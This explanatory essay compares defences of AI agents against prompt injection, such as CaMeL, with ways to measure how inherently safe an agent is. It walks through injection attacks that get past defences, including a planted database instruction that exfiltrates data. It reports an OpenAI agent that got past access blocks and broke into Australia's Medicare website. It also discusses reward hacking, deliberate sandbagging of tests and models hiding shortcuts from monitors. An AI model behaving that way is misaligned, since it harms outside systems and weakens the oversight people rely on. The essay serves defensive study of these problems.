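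"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" describes six designs. In the most restrictive, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. A shop's chatbot, for example, might only be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or point to the password page. Text in the shop's data can't redirect the chatbot, but the chatbot can only take actions its designers thought to include.

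In a looser design, the model writes its plan before it reads any data. If a user asks it to email today's schedule to their boss, it commits to reading the calendar and then emailing the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a step or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the whole message.

Another design gives each document to a separate model that can return only a limited answer. To collect this month's invoices, for example, a separate copy of the model reads each file and answers yes or no. The worst a malicious file can cause is being wrongly counted as an invoice, which its author could also achieve by sending a fake invoice. This is the most convincing of the six designs because the designer can state the worst case in a sentence. It works only when a task splits into small questions with short answers.

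Two of the remaining designs use one model to plan and another to read, and CaMeL combines both designs. The last design removes the user's request from the model's input before the model writes its reply, so a customer who demands a huge discount cannot influence how the chatbot words its offer.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind and ETH Zürich, separates trusted instructions from untrusted data. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

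1. The *privileged model* sees the user's request and a description of the tools, but never the email.
2. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the language Python. The program fetches the last email, has somebody else extract Bob's address from it and sends the reminder to that address.
3. An *interpreter*, which is ordinary software and not a model, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and tags it with its source and with who may read it.
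4. The *quarantined model*, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter stores the address under a name, and the privileged model never sees it.
5. The interpreter tags the address as untrusted too, because it came from an untrusted email.
6. Before sending, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. If the address is one the user trusts, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter can ask the user.

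Suppose the email contains an instruction to delete the user's files. The instruction may fool the quarantined model, but that model has no tools and the program has no line that deletes anything, so the files are not deleted. The first four steps provide this protection, as did an earlier proposal by Willison. The CaMeL researchers found a gap in that proposal. An attacker can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the program will then send the message there. The tags and policies are meant to close that gap.

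CaMeL provides more than one kind of safety under the worst-output test. Nothing the quarantined model outputs can add an action to the program, so the design removes the hazard that a stranger's text will choose the actions. The output can still contain a wrong address, and whether it gets through depends on the policies, which are active safeguards that somebody has to write and keep up to date. The policies are also the only protection against a bad output from the privileged model, because CaMeL relies on that model to write a program that does what the user asked. It was not designed to contain a privileged model that works against the user.

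The tags can also fail. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a program that should keep a bank balance secret. The program starts by recording that the customer is rich, then changes the record if the balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never marks the record as secret, and a later line can reveal it. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with computer-checked proofs that its tags follow the data everywhere. On a set of banking tasks, two of 1,296 attacks against it succeeded.

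### What CaMeL costs and what gets past it

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises the original result as eliminating nearly all attacks with comparable task performance. Tests from 2026 confirm the security but show a larger drop in task performance than that summary suggests.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest comparison with undefended agents. It tested systems in which one agent delegates work to several specialists, using five models of very different ability. On 112 professional tasks, giving every agent its own CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points.

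*SecureClaw* (2026) includes a re-run of CaMeL on AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. None of the 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%), while SecureClaw, a rival defence, completed 59 (61%). In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, four of five undefended models completed between 73% and 89% of AgentDojo's tasks. Those results are only roughly comparable with the re-run, because the models and set-up may differ.

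Most of the lost tasks failed because the planner has to write the program before seeing the data. An ordinary agent can try something else when it gets an unexpected result, but a CaMeL agent can only follow the branches its planner planned for. In some of the professional tasks, a specialist could not find data for the requested dates and returned figures for nearby dates. The program did not check the dates, so it used the wrong figures.

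Peters-Gill and colleagues also switched off CaMeL's policies, so the performance losses they measured come from the fixed program alone. The policies reduce performance more than the fixed program does. Garby and colleagues report that switching them on halves CaMeL's success rate on the banking tasks.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to restrict, because the planner cannot see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program covering every situation it could anticipate. These programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches on the AgentDojo benchmark. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading undefended models.

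The extra branches also give an attacker more ways to misdirect the agent. A program for browsing the web usually includes a branch that closes cookie notices. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. The attacker had only chosen among actions already in the program. Policies help little here, because the same click could log in, delete something or open a malicious page.

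Peters-Gill and colleagues found another vulnerability in a system whose agents were each secure alone. They asked the system to send Julie a summary of some job applicants, and planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The instruction did not affect the agent that read the database or the coordinating agent. But the coordinator put the summary into a sentence addressed to a third agent, which sends messages. That agent treated the whole sentence as a trusted request from its user and emailed the data to the attacker.

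The fix is to pass instructions and data between agents separately. Across five models, with 949 attacks on each, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and 0% with the fix. The fix lowered success on the professional tasks by another 3.2 points, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

The averages hide large differences between models. Without any defence, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5. A company using GPT-5.5 may still need CaMeL, because these were fixed attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues cite large-scale tests in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every leading model. Willison argues that a defence that stops 99% of attacks is a failure in security, because attackers keep trying until they find the rest. There is also better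 evidence for a success rate of zero when it follows from the system's design than when it is only measured in a test, since an engineer can see why the quarantined model cannot send mail.

Software can also check the whole written program before any of it runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rule that nobody may disconnect a company computer without approval. CaMeL would detect the missing approval only when it reached the line that disconnects the computer, perhaps after hours of work. The system in *CaMeLoT* first examines every path through the program and sends the program back for repair if it finds a violation. It sometimes rejects a safe program because it treats loops more cautiously than necessary.

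### The Medicare breach

All these designs assume an outside attacker. But in June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website although nobody had attacked the agent or asked it to break in.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website of the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. The AI Incident Database records that the agent got past repeated access blocks.

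The agent found that the server would run instructions sent through the public reporting page without an account or password. It listed files on the server, read parts of the internal program files and settings, and wrote a small test file and read it back. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. According to *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026), the Australian government had also found no access to personal information, but knew of three other government systems that the agent may have reached.

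This describes what the agent did. To apply the worst-output test, an investigator would also need to know what the agent could have done from a server that ran its commands, and in particular whether that server had any connection to patient records.

Whether tighter restrictions would have prevented the breach depends on what they restricted. Limiting the agent's credentials would have made no difference, because it used none. A sandbox that allowed web access would not have helped either, because the harm occurred on an outside site that the agent could still have reached. A list of approved websites would probably have failed too, since anyone drawing one up for research on medical spending would probably have included Medicare's statistics site.

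Restricting the agent to reading web pages might not have stopped the attack. Reading a page requires sending a request, and a reporting service expects requests that contain a query. The attack went through that same page. Even if the designer intends the requests to be "read-only", the worst output is whatever the server can be made to do with them.

Two restrictions would have worked. OpenAI could have given the agent a downloaded copy of the public statistics and no live connection. Or it could have provided a tool that lets the agent choose a year and a type of treatment from fixed lists and then writes the request itself, so that the agent can't insert an instruction to the server. Either restriction would have stopped the agent from following up a source nobody had anticipated, and being able to do that is much of the reason for using an agent to do research.

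The Rule of Two would apparently have allowed the Medicare agent. One of Meta's examples is a research assistant that reads untrusted pages and sends requests to arbitrary addresses, which the rule permits as long as the assistant has no access to private data or sensitive systems. The Medicare agent started without such access and gained some by breaking in. Meta says that the rule is not sufficient against threats other than prompt injection, such as agents' mistakes and excessive privileges. CaMeL has the same limit, which matters here because the agent's own planning was at fault.

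Monitoring did not stop the Medicare breach. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, almost two months after it happened, during a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI told the Australian agency on 10 September. In July, OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then strengthened the isolation of its riskier research and tightened internet access, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*. Tighter internet access could also help prevent a breach like the Medicare one, if it removes connections rather than only monitoring them.

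### Systems that only answer

The more radical option is not to build an agent at all. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this approach, which he called tool AI. His example was a route planner, which finds the best way to drive somewhere and shows it on a map, but leaves the driving to the user.

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, and his colleagues propose a more ambitious version in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their Scientist AI would have no goals of its own. It would build theories to explain its observations and use them to answer questions, estimating how uncertain each answer is. They want scientists to use it for research, including on how to safely build even more capable AI, and want it to check the actions of AI agents. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to pursue the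 idea.

An AI system without tools may still have goals, because its answers affect the world. A forecast that a bank will fail can start a run that makes it fail, and a system rewarded for accurate forecasts might learn to make forecasts that come true because people believe them. Bengio and colleagues suggest training the system on an objective that does not depend on its interactions with the world. They also suggest restricting it to counterfactual questions, such as what would happen to the bank if nobody ever read the forecast. The system then gains nothing by influencing its readers.

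The proposal thus makes two separate claims, that the system has no tools and that it has no goals. An engineer can check for tools by inspecting the system's connections. The absence of goals is much harder to verify because it concerns the model's tendencies, and it would have to hold for a system more capable than the people checking it.

*MONA* (2025) keeps the agent but changes how developers train it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward at the end of a task reinforces the steps that led to it, including early ones whose purpose nobody understood. Suppose an agent first writes the tests for a program and then the program itself. It can learn to write feeble tests, because the reward comes later, when its program passes them. MONA scores each step on its own and ignores the rewards that follow:

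*Reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval*

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to act with foresight, but the foresight comes from the overseer. The agent has no reason to learn a long strategy that the overseer cannot follow, because such a strategy earns no extra approval. It is rewarded for writing weak tests only if the overseer approves of them. The agent may still learn to cheat within a single step, which the paper treats as the easier problem.

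MONA fails the worst-output test, and was not designed to pass. A model trained with MONA can still do anything its tools allow. The method makes one kind of bad behaviour less likely, so it reduces the risk but does not remove the hazard.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

The main objection to tool AI and Scientist AI is that anyone can turn a predictor into an agent by acting on its answers. A short program can prompt the predictor for the command a skilled engineer would type next, run that command, add the result to the prompt and repeat. Today's agents work in much the same way. The model only produces text, and as Garby and colleagues describe it, a surrounding program carries out the instructions in that text and puts the results into the next prompt. A person can also do the program's job, though more slowly, by typing the suggested commands and entering the results.

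The owner can leave out the loop, like any other connection, only if they control every use of the system, as a laboratory with one machine in a locked room does. A company that sells answers to other people's software can't keep the loop out, because any customer can write it in an afternoon, and with open weights nobody can prevent it. The fourth premise is that the absence of a hazard is hard to undo. A general predictor does far worse on this than a model trained on filtered data, because nobody has to teach the predictor anything to make it hazardous.

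Supporters of Scientist AI can answer that the objection confuses two dangers. If a person puts a predictor in a loop, the resulting agent serves that person's aims, whereas Bengio and colleagues mainly fear an agent with aims that nobody chose. This is a good answer to the worry about loss of control, but it concedes that people could misuse the predictor. It also depends on people choosing the predictor's questions carefully. If someone asks an accurate predictor what a ruthless agent would do next, it will describe that step, and the loop will carry it out.

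A designer could instead limit the form of the answers. A system that returns only a probability cannot output a computer program, just as the model that sorts invoices can only output yes or no. But a patient user could propose one command after another and ask the system how likely each is to succeed. The limit makes this process slower and more expensive, but not impossible.

The predictor could also be used to restrain agents that other people build. It would estimate the chance that an agent's next action does serious harm, and the system would block the action if the chance were too high. This may be the most useful thing a Scientist AI could do. It is also an active safeguard, since the agent keeps its tools and its safety depends on the predictor judging every action correctly.

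The objection is weakest against systems that do one narrow job. Running a model that predicts protein shapes in a loop only predicts protein shapes faster. The system cannot break into a website, because it has no connection to one and the model never learned anything about websites. Somebody who wanted a general agent would find it easier to start from another model than to convert this one. Tool AI is therefore safest when it is narrow, and limiting a general question-answering system to being a tool gives much less protection.

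## How the inherent safety of an AI system could be measured

A company that has cut an agent's permissions, or filtered a model's training data, will want to know how much safer the result is than the alternative. Chemical engineers built their indices for the same kind of comparison, and the faults of those indices help to specify a measure for AI. It needs to do four things:

- Name the hazard. Nobody can score "safe" on its own, but an analyst can score "able to delete or leak the company's customer records".
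- Rank alternative designs. The result has to separate two versions that a designer might really choose between, which a pass mark does not do.
- Use facts that are available early, while changing the design is still cheap.
- Give no credit for add-on safeguards, such as a better monitor.

Much is known early about an agent's connections, and an analyst can score a design that exists only as a settings file. Capabilities are harder to score early because nobody can tell from a training plan what skills a model will have. Before training, the developer knows little more than what text it removed from the training data and perhaps how some small pilot models turned out.

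### What existing measures measure

None of the common AI measures meets all four requirements, though most of them were built for other purposes.

| Measure | Names a hazard | Ranks designs | Works early | Ignores safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour benchmarks | Usually | Yes | No | No |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Yes | Yes | No | Largely, if testers get round refusals |
| Indices that grade companies | No | No | No | No |
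| Indices that describe agents | No | No | No | Not applicable |
| Risk scores for agents | Seldom | Roughly | Yes | Seldom |

A behaviour benchmark puts a system into test situations and counts how often it misbehaves. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, defines an "unsafe action rate" as the fraction of scenarios in which the agent breaks a policy. The rate falls if the developer removes a dangerous tool, but it also falls if the model learns to refuse or a filter blocks the action. It also doesn't measure the size of the harm, since deleting a draft and deleting a database each count as one violation.

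*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) uses a Blast Radius Index to estimate the size of the damage, as a weighted sum of the data stolen, the files changed and the privileges gained. This is an improvement, but the index counts only damage done during the test, so an agent with access to everything would score zero if it behaved well.

Dangerous-capability tests are the best existing measure of what a model can do, because testers try to elicit the capability being tested. But they can only be run on a trained model, and a model's failure on one is hard to interpret.

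Indices that grade companies mostly measure openness. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, for example, Google earns a point for disclosing the name of its web crawler and how sites can opt out. A company could earn every point of this kind even if its system were very hazardous. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) is a database that describes the components, uses and safety practices of deployed agents without ranking them. It reports that developers publish plenty about capabilities but little about safety.

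### Scores for agents

Since 2025, researchers have proposed several agent scores that are much more like the chemical indices. *MI9* (2025) scores twelve criteria from 0 to 3 and gives equal weight to three headings: autonomy, adaptability and continuity. Persistent memory raises the score, but there is no heading for what the agent can reach.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including system reach, blast radius (the scale of potential harm) and reversibility, and averages the scores. Averaging can hide a high score on one dimension. In the paper's example, a system that advises doctors or bankers averages only 1.42, below the 1.5 that marks medium risk, although it scores the maximum for data sensitivity. ARC therefore puts any agent with a single 3 in the top risk tier.

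Under that rule, the average no longer affects an agent's tier, because an agent can average 1.5 only if it scores at least 2 on some dimension, and a single 2 already puts it in the middle tier. Liu and colleagues score seven types of agent, placing four in the top tier, three in the middle and none in the bottom. The tiers may be a sensible way to decide which agents need a thorough review, but a designer cannot use them to determine which of two high-risk versions is better.

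The scores also depend on who assigns them. Under ARC's rubric, an agent with full authority to execute transactions scores 3 for action authority. Yet the illustrative transaction agent, which carries out purchases and payments, scores 1, so it falls in the middle tier with the autocomplete tool for programmers.

In *AgentRiskBOM*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) gave 13 open-source agents risk scores out of 100, then rescored them with different weights to test how much the results depended on the formula. AutoGPT scored highest under the original weights, at 71. The two rankings were fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.73, but only 46% of the agents kept the same label, such as "moderate" or "elevated". Dutta and Moharir recommend the score for deciding what to review first and for spotting changes between versions, not for certifying an agent.

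Another fault of a plain sum is that enough harmless tools can outscore one dangerous tool. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) weight each tool by severity and cap the total, so that the number of tools alone can never move an agent into a higher tier. But once an agent reaches the cap, further tools add nothing to that part of the score, however dangerous they are.

These scores most often depart from inherent safety by rewarding oversight. In ARC, an agent gets the lowest autonomy score if a person must approve every action. Narayanan and Nagaraj reserve their highest impact score for agents that can write to a trading or credit system without human confirmation. Dutta and Moharir add points for missing logs and approval steps, and the scoring system from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, has a mitigation factor. The lowest level in CERT/CC's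 *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* mixes the two kinds of safety, since it requires both human oversight, which is a procedural safeguard, and that the agent has no right to execute code, which is a real restriction.

All this is reasonable if the aim is to estimate risk. The Mond index dealt with the same problem by calculating scores with and without credit for safeguards, and an AI score could do the same.

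### Five candidate quantities

A measure for AI could instead start from quantities with units, as Lawrence did when he replaced points with deaths.

| Quantity | Unit | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | Percentage points on a named test | How much skill the removal took away |
| Recovery cost | Dollars, at a stated date | How hard the removal is to undo |
| Reach | A list of systems, or their number | What the agent can touch |
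| Reversible share | Percentage of kinds of action | How much of the damage the owner could undo |
| Worst credible loss | Dollars, records or deaths | How bad the accident could be |

The capability gap is the difference in score between a model with a skill removed and an otherwise identical model that keeps it. For Anthropic's weapons filter, it was 2.9 points. The gap measures how much of the skill was removed, but the hazard depends on how much remains. A model whose score falls from 90% to 60% has a gap of 30 points and may still be dangerous, while a model that had almost none of the skill to begin with has a gap near zero and may be harmless. Reports should therefore give the remaining score alongside the gap. Both figures can also make a hidden skill look like a missing one, so testers should measure them again after fine-tuning the model on unrelated text.

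Recovery cost addresses that problem, because it is low when the skill is only hidden. But it can also be low when the skill really is missing, as it was for the protein models, where recovery took under $100 of computing. Any measured cost is an upper limit, because it is the price of the cheapest attack tried so far. At constant prices, more research can only lower it. Developers should report the parts of the cost separately, because they change at different speeds. If recovery takes $80 of computing and $50,000 of data, almost the whole cost disappears once somebody publishes the data.

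*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines an agent's blast radius as the resources and effects that one mistake or compromise can reach before a new authorisation decision is required. It depends on the agent's credentials, file permissions and network routes, and on any services that will act for it. A warning in the prompt does not reduce it.

The analyst has to count the systems an agent can reach through other systems, as well as those it can reach directly. Suppose an agent can change the instructions of a build server, and that server holds a password for the live website. The agent's direct reach is the build server, but its effective reach also includes the website. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) makes the same distinction with a numerical radius. In a worked example, one agent's radius rises from about 0.05 to 0.22 when the calculation uses effective rather than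 direct reach.

A plain count treats a test server and a payroll system as equal. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives each resource a score from 0 to 1 and each session a budget:

*Maximum blast radius = permitted resources whose score fits within the remaining budget*

If the budget is 0.5 and the agent has used 0.2, it can still access a test database scored at 0.1 but not a customer database scored at 0.8. Somebody has to choose those scores, which raises the same problem as choosing weights. Software enforces the budget by checking each request, so a strict measure of the hazard would include all the permitted resources and ignore the budget.

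Muruaga's testing method may be more useful than the formula. Most benchmarks attack the model and record whether the attack changes its behavior. Muruaga assumes the model is already compromised and inserts the attacker's command into the session after the agent's first legitimate command. The result then depends only on the system around the model, so the worst-output test can be scored as a percentage. With Muruaga's controls, successful data theft on AgentDojo fell from between 75% and 100%, depending on the domain, to zero. Destructive actions fell from 38.6% to 4.0%. The score still includes protection provided by the checking software, and the test uses a benchmark's ready-made attacks, which may not be the worst ones possible.

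**Reversibility.** The share of actions that the owner can reverse is the easiest of the five quantities to manipulate. If an agent has ten kinds of action and two are irreversible, the share is 80%. Adding thirty harmless reversible kinds raises it to 95%, though the agent can still do the same damage. The number of irreversible kinds of action is a better measure, and Muruaga caps the irreversible effects in a session. Either measure needs a time limit for reversal, because restoring a database within a minute is very different from restoring it within a month. A backup should count only if the agent cannot reach it. Backups don't help with leaks, because the owner cannot make recipients forget what they have read.

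**Worst credible loss.** The last quantity is the closest to what the National Research Council recommended for chemicals, which was to ask how bad the accident could be if every safeguard failed. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives a formula for expected harm that shows how to get there:

*Expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius*

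The probability comes from the chance *h* of a harmful action at each step, over *T* steps:

*Probability = 1 − (1 − h)^T*

An agent that can reach 2,000 accounts and could lose $500 from each could cause $1 million of harm. If *h* is one in a thousand and the agent takes 100 steps, the probability of harm is 9.5% and the expected harm is about $95,000. Doubling the steps raises the probability to 18.1%, slightly less than double, although the paper says the probability grows faster than the number of steps. A monitor that makes harmful actions ten times rarer cuts the expected harm to about $10,000. But *h* is very hard to estimate, because harmful actions are rare and attackers work to make past rates misleading.

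Setting the probability to 1 removes the need to guess it and excludes any benefit from monitoring. The worst loss is then $1 million with or without monitoring, and it falls to $10,000 only if the owner cuts the agent's reach to 20 accounts. The count should include accounts the agent could reach through dormant permissions, because an attacker may activate those permissions.

Worst credible loss depends heavily on which outcomes count as credible. In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil engineer explains that the oil industry treats an exploding reactor as a credible scenario, but not a meteor strike. The essay takes human extinction as the worst credible outcome for advanced AI in general. Whether or not that is right, a measure that gives every advanced model the same result can't rank designs. Worst credible loss therefore works well for an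 agent with a prepaid account but badly for a general model that anyone can use for anything.

### An illustrative index for a coding agent

The small index below is an illustration made for this reference, in the style of the prototype chemical index. Nobody has validated it, and the bands are guesses. The named hazard is the harm a coding agent could do to a company's own data and services while it works. A lower score is better.

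| Property | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company systems within reach | None | 1–3 | 4–10 | 11–30 | More |
| Confidential files or records it can read | None | Up to 1,000 | Up to 100,000 | Up to 10 million | More |
| Outside addresses it can send data to | None | 1 | 2–10 | 11–100 | More |
| Irreversible kinds of action | None | 1–2 | 3–5 | 6–10 | More |
| Worst credible loss | Up to $1,000 | Up to $10,000 | Up to $100,000 | Up to $1 million | More |

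The index leaves out the capability gap and recovery cost because all the configurations use the same model. It also leaves out harm to outsiders, so an agent breaking into someone else's website, as in the Medicare breach, would add no points.

In the connected configuration, the agent has internet access and credentials for the company's live web shop. In the isolated configuration, it works on a copy of the source code on a separate machine. That machine also runs the model and has no network connection, so a developer carries the finished code out by hand.

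| Property | Connected | Score | Isolated | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | 12 | 3 | None | 0 |
| Files or records | 400,000 | 3 | 300 | 1 |
| Addresses | Any | 4 | None | 0 |
| Irreversible actions | 7 kinds | 3 | None | 0 |
| Worst credible loss | $2 million | 4 | $500 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **17** | | **1** |

It is obvious without an index which of these is inherently safer, but scoring them is still useful because it makes the assessor state two decisions explicitly.

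One hazard the index omits is a hidden flaw in the finished code. The isolated agent could write such a flaw, and if the developer's review missed it, it would reach the live shop. This hazard is equally large in both configurations, and the index omits it only because the definition is limited to what the agent does while it works. With a wider definition, the isolated agent's worst credible loss might also be $2 million.

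The other decision is how to score sandboxes. Suppose the company runs the agent in a sandbox on a developer's laptop, and the laptop holds the credentials and the internet connection. The walls of the sandbox are a passive safeguard, so a strict analyst ignores them and gives this version 17 points, the same as having no sandbox. This is consistent, though it seems harsh because a good sandbox is much better than none. A second score that counts the safeguards can show that benefit.

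### A close comparison

Companies often want something between the extremes, because tighter containment also makes an agent less capable, as *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) points out. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that agents with overly narrow permissions made decisions from incomplete information. Suppose the company considers two compromises. The browsing version can use the whole internet to look up documentation but has no credentials. The internal version can work on four of the company's systems but has no internet access.

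| Property | Browsing | Score | Internal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | None | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Files or records | 300 | 1 | 50,000 | 2 |
| Addresses | Any | 4 | None | 0 |
| Irreversible actions | 1 kind | 1 | 3 kinds | 2 |
| Worst credible loss | $60,000 | 2 | $120,000 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **8** | | **9** |

The browsing version scores better by one point. If the company worries most about leaks and doubles the weight of outside addresses, the totals become 12 and 9, and the internal version scores better.

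Changing the bands can also reverse the order of the two versions, even if the weights stay the same. If the second band for systems began at five instead of four, and the $100,000 limit for losses rose to $150,000, the internal version would drop from 9 points to 7 and the browsing version would stay at 8. I can't think of a good reason to prefer either set of limits.

The separate scores are much more informative than the totals. The browsing version can leak the source code but cannot damage any company system, while the internal version can damage four systems but cannot leak anything, so they need different remedies. Limiting the browsing version to five documentation sites would take two points off its score, and moving the customer records elsewhere would help only the internal version.

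The profile also gives a reason not to combine the two versions. An agent with both sets of permissions could send 50,000 customer records to a stranger, which neither version can do alone. If that raised the worst credible loss to $900,000, the summed score would rise only to 13, less than the 17 points the two versions have between them, even though combining them creates a serious new hazard.

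### A failed test is weak evidence of absence

People can discover a model's capabilities only by testing for them, and a badly designed test may miss a capability the model has. By contrast, an engineer can check whether a chemical plant still stores methyl isocyanate by inspecting the tank.

Part of the problem is statistical. If testers make 300 independent attempts to get a model to do something and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. If it were 1%, an attacker who made 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

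The larger problem is that testers try only the methods they know. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that a model has a skill. If their tests would miss a real skill one time in twenty, finding no sign of it lowers that probability to about 5%. If the tests would miss it half the time, the probability falls only to 33%. So the same result can be strong or weak evidence, depending on the miss rate, which developers rarely know. Anthropic (2025) admitted in a pilot risk report that it lacked high confidence in its attempts to bring out its model's sabotage capabilities. A model may also do badly on purpose. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives this possibility its own heading in its assessment of weapons risks.

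A safety test may not exist yet when a model is released. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to be unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. This matters because monitors rely on that reasoning. People did not know about the ability at release because the benchmark for it did not exist.

Developers could estimate the miss rate by teaching a copy of the model a harmless skill, training it to conceal the skill, and counting how often testers fail to find it. This would be a fair check on the testers, though a planted skill may be easier or harder to find than one the model picked up by itself. Until developers know the miss rate, an index should treat a capability that testers haven't found as missing data. If it scored every such capability as zero, as the prototype chemical index scored its blanks, it would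 favour the developer with the weakest tests. It would be more honest to report a range, from the score if the capability is absent to the score if it is present.

This problem affects an agent's reach less, because most of that reach is in the settings. But the settings don't show all of it, and someone reading the Medicare agent's permissions would not have learned that a public reporting page would run the agent's commands.

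### When the measure becomes the target

If developers reward a model for its score on a safety measure, training changes the model in whatever way improves that score. A company can game a chemical safety index on paper, but the chemicals themselves do not change in response to the score.

Google found an example in a small training run that was not part of any production model. The training had put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning, and Google analysed the run to estimate the effect on shortcuts, which are ways to earn the reward without doing the task properly. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during the run, according to the passage Cheng quotes from Google's October 2026 safety report.

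Solutions that looked like shortcuts became 26% more common, even though counting those words would have shown a great improvement in safety. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46 for every 100 shortcuts at the start. In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the model to mention them less.

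Training a model to pass a test for deception can turn what the engineer in MIRI's essay would call an evident failure into a hidden one. A flat tyre on the road is evident, while a flat spare stays hidden until the driver needs it. Similarly, a model that passes the test may have learned to be honest, or it may have learned to recognise the test. Developers can reduce the problem by keeping some tests out of training and by not using the results to choose between versions of the model. The second condition is awkward for an index meant to help designers choose.

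Training can change what a model writes but not what it has permission to do, so reach and worst credible loss are safer targets, although people can still game them. In the illustrative index, the connected agent scores 3 for its seven irreversible kinds of action. If the company merged its seven commands into one called "manage records", the score would fall to 1, but the agent could still do everything it could do before.

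## Do inherent safety claims survive the demand for more capability?

A score for an agent's reach goes out of date as soon as somebody gives the agent another password. Owners often have reasons to do that, because customers, competitors and their own staff reward systems that can do more. Under that pressure, a claim that a design is inherently safer can fail in three ways:

- Somebody reverses the restriction, as Union Carbide did in 1978 when it brought methyl isocyanate into its carbaryl process.
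- The restriction stays, but the system around it grows, as when an owner gives a filtered model a search tool.
- The hazard moves to another product, site or user, as it did when the rebuilt Flixborough works began to use phenol made elsewhere.

Chemical companies have faced this pressure for decades, and sometimes it has favoured the safer design.

### Are safer plants cheaper?

Kletz thought safer plants were often cheaper, and called a 1984 book *Cheaper, Safer Plants*. Smaller vessels generally cost less to build, and a plant with fewer hazards needs fewer alarms and automatic shutdowns. Lawrence adds that the hidden work of testing and maintaining this safety equipment can double its expected cost. If the safer plant is also cheaper, its owner has no financial reason to undo the design.

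Vinyl acetate is a promising example. One process makes it from gases at atmospheric pressure and converts only 10–15% of the feed on each pass, so the plant has to store a lot of corrosive acetic acid and recover the unreacted feed. Another process runs in liquid and converts 95–98%. It also makes its own acetic acid from a by-product, so the plant needs neither the acid store nor the recovery equipment. However, it runs at 30 atmospheres, so the pressure hazard is greater.

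Lawrence tested the general claim on the six routes to methyl methacrylate, using 1988 costs for Western European plants. The table shows the share of the variation in each cost that the prototype index accounts for.

| Cost | Share accounted for by the index score |
|---|---|
| Raw materials | 31% |
| Main plant equipment | 52% |
| Total investment, including offices and utilities | 59% |
| Full cash cost of production | 82% |
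| Full cash cost plus a 20% return on investment | 90% |

Lawrence counts anything above 70% as a good correlation for data of this type. By that standard, the index correlates well with the cost of making the product but not with the cost of building the plant, although he writes in his concluding chapter that it correlates well with both.

Even the 90% depends heavily on one route, acetone cyanohydrin, which has both the worst safety score and the highest cost, at 2,412 German marks a tonne with the return included. Leaving it out lowers the figure to 69%. The number of steps alone accounts for 88% of the variation in that cost, so the seven properties in the index add almost nothing. The cheapest route on this measure, ethylene via methyl propionate, has only the third-best safety score.

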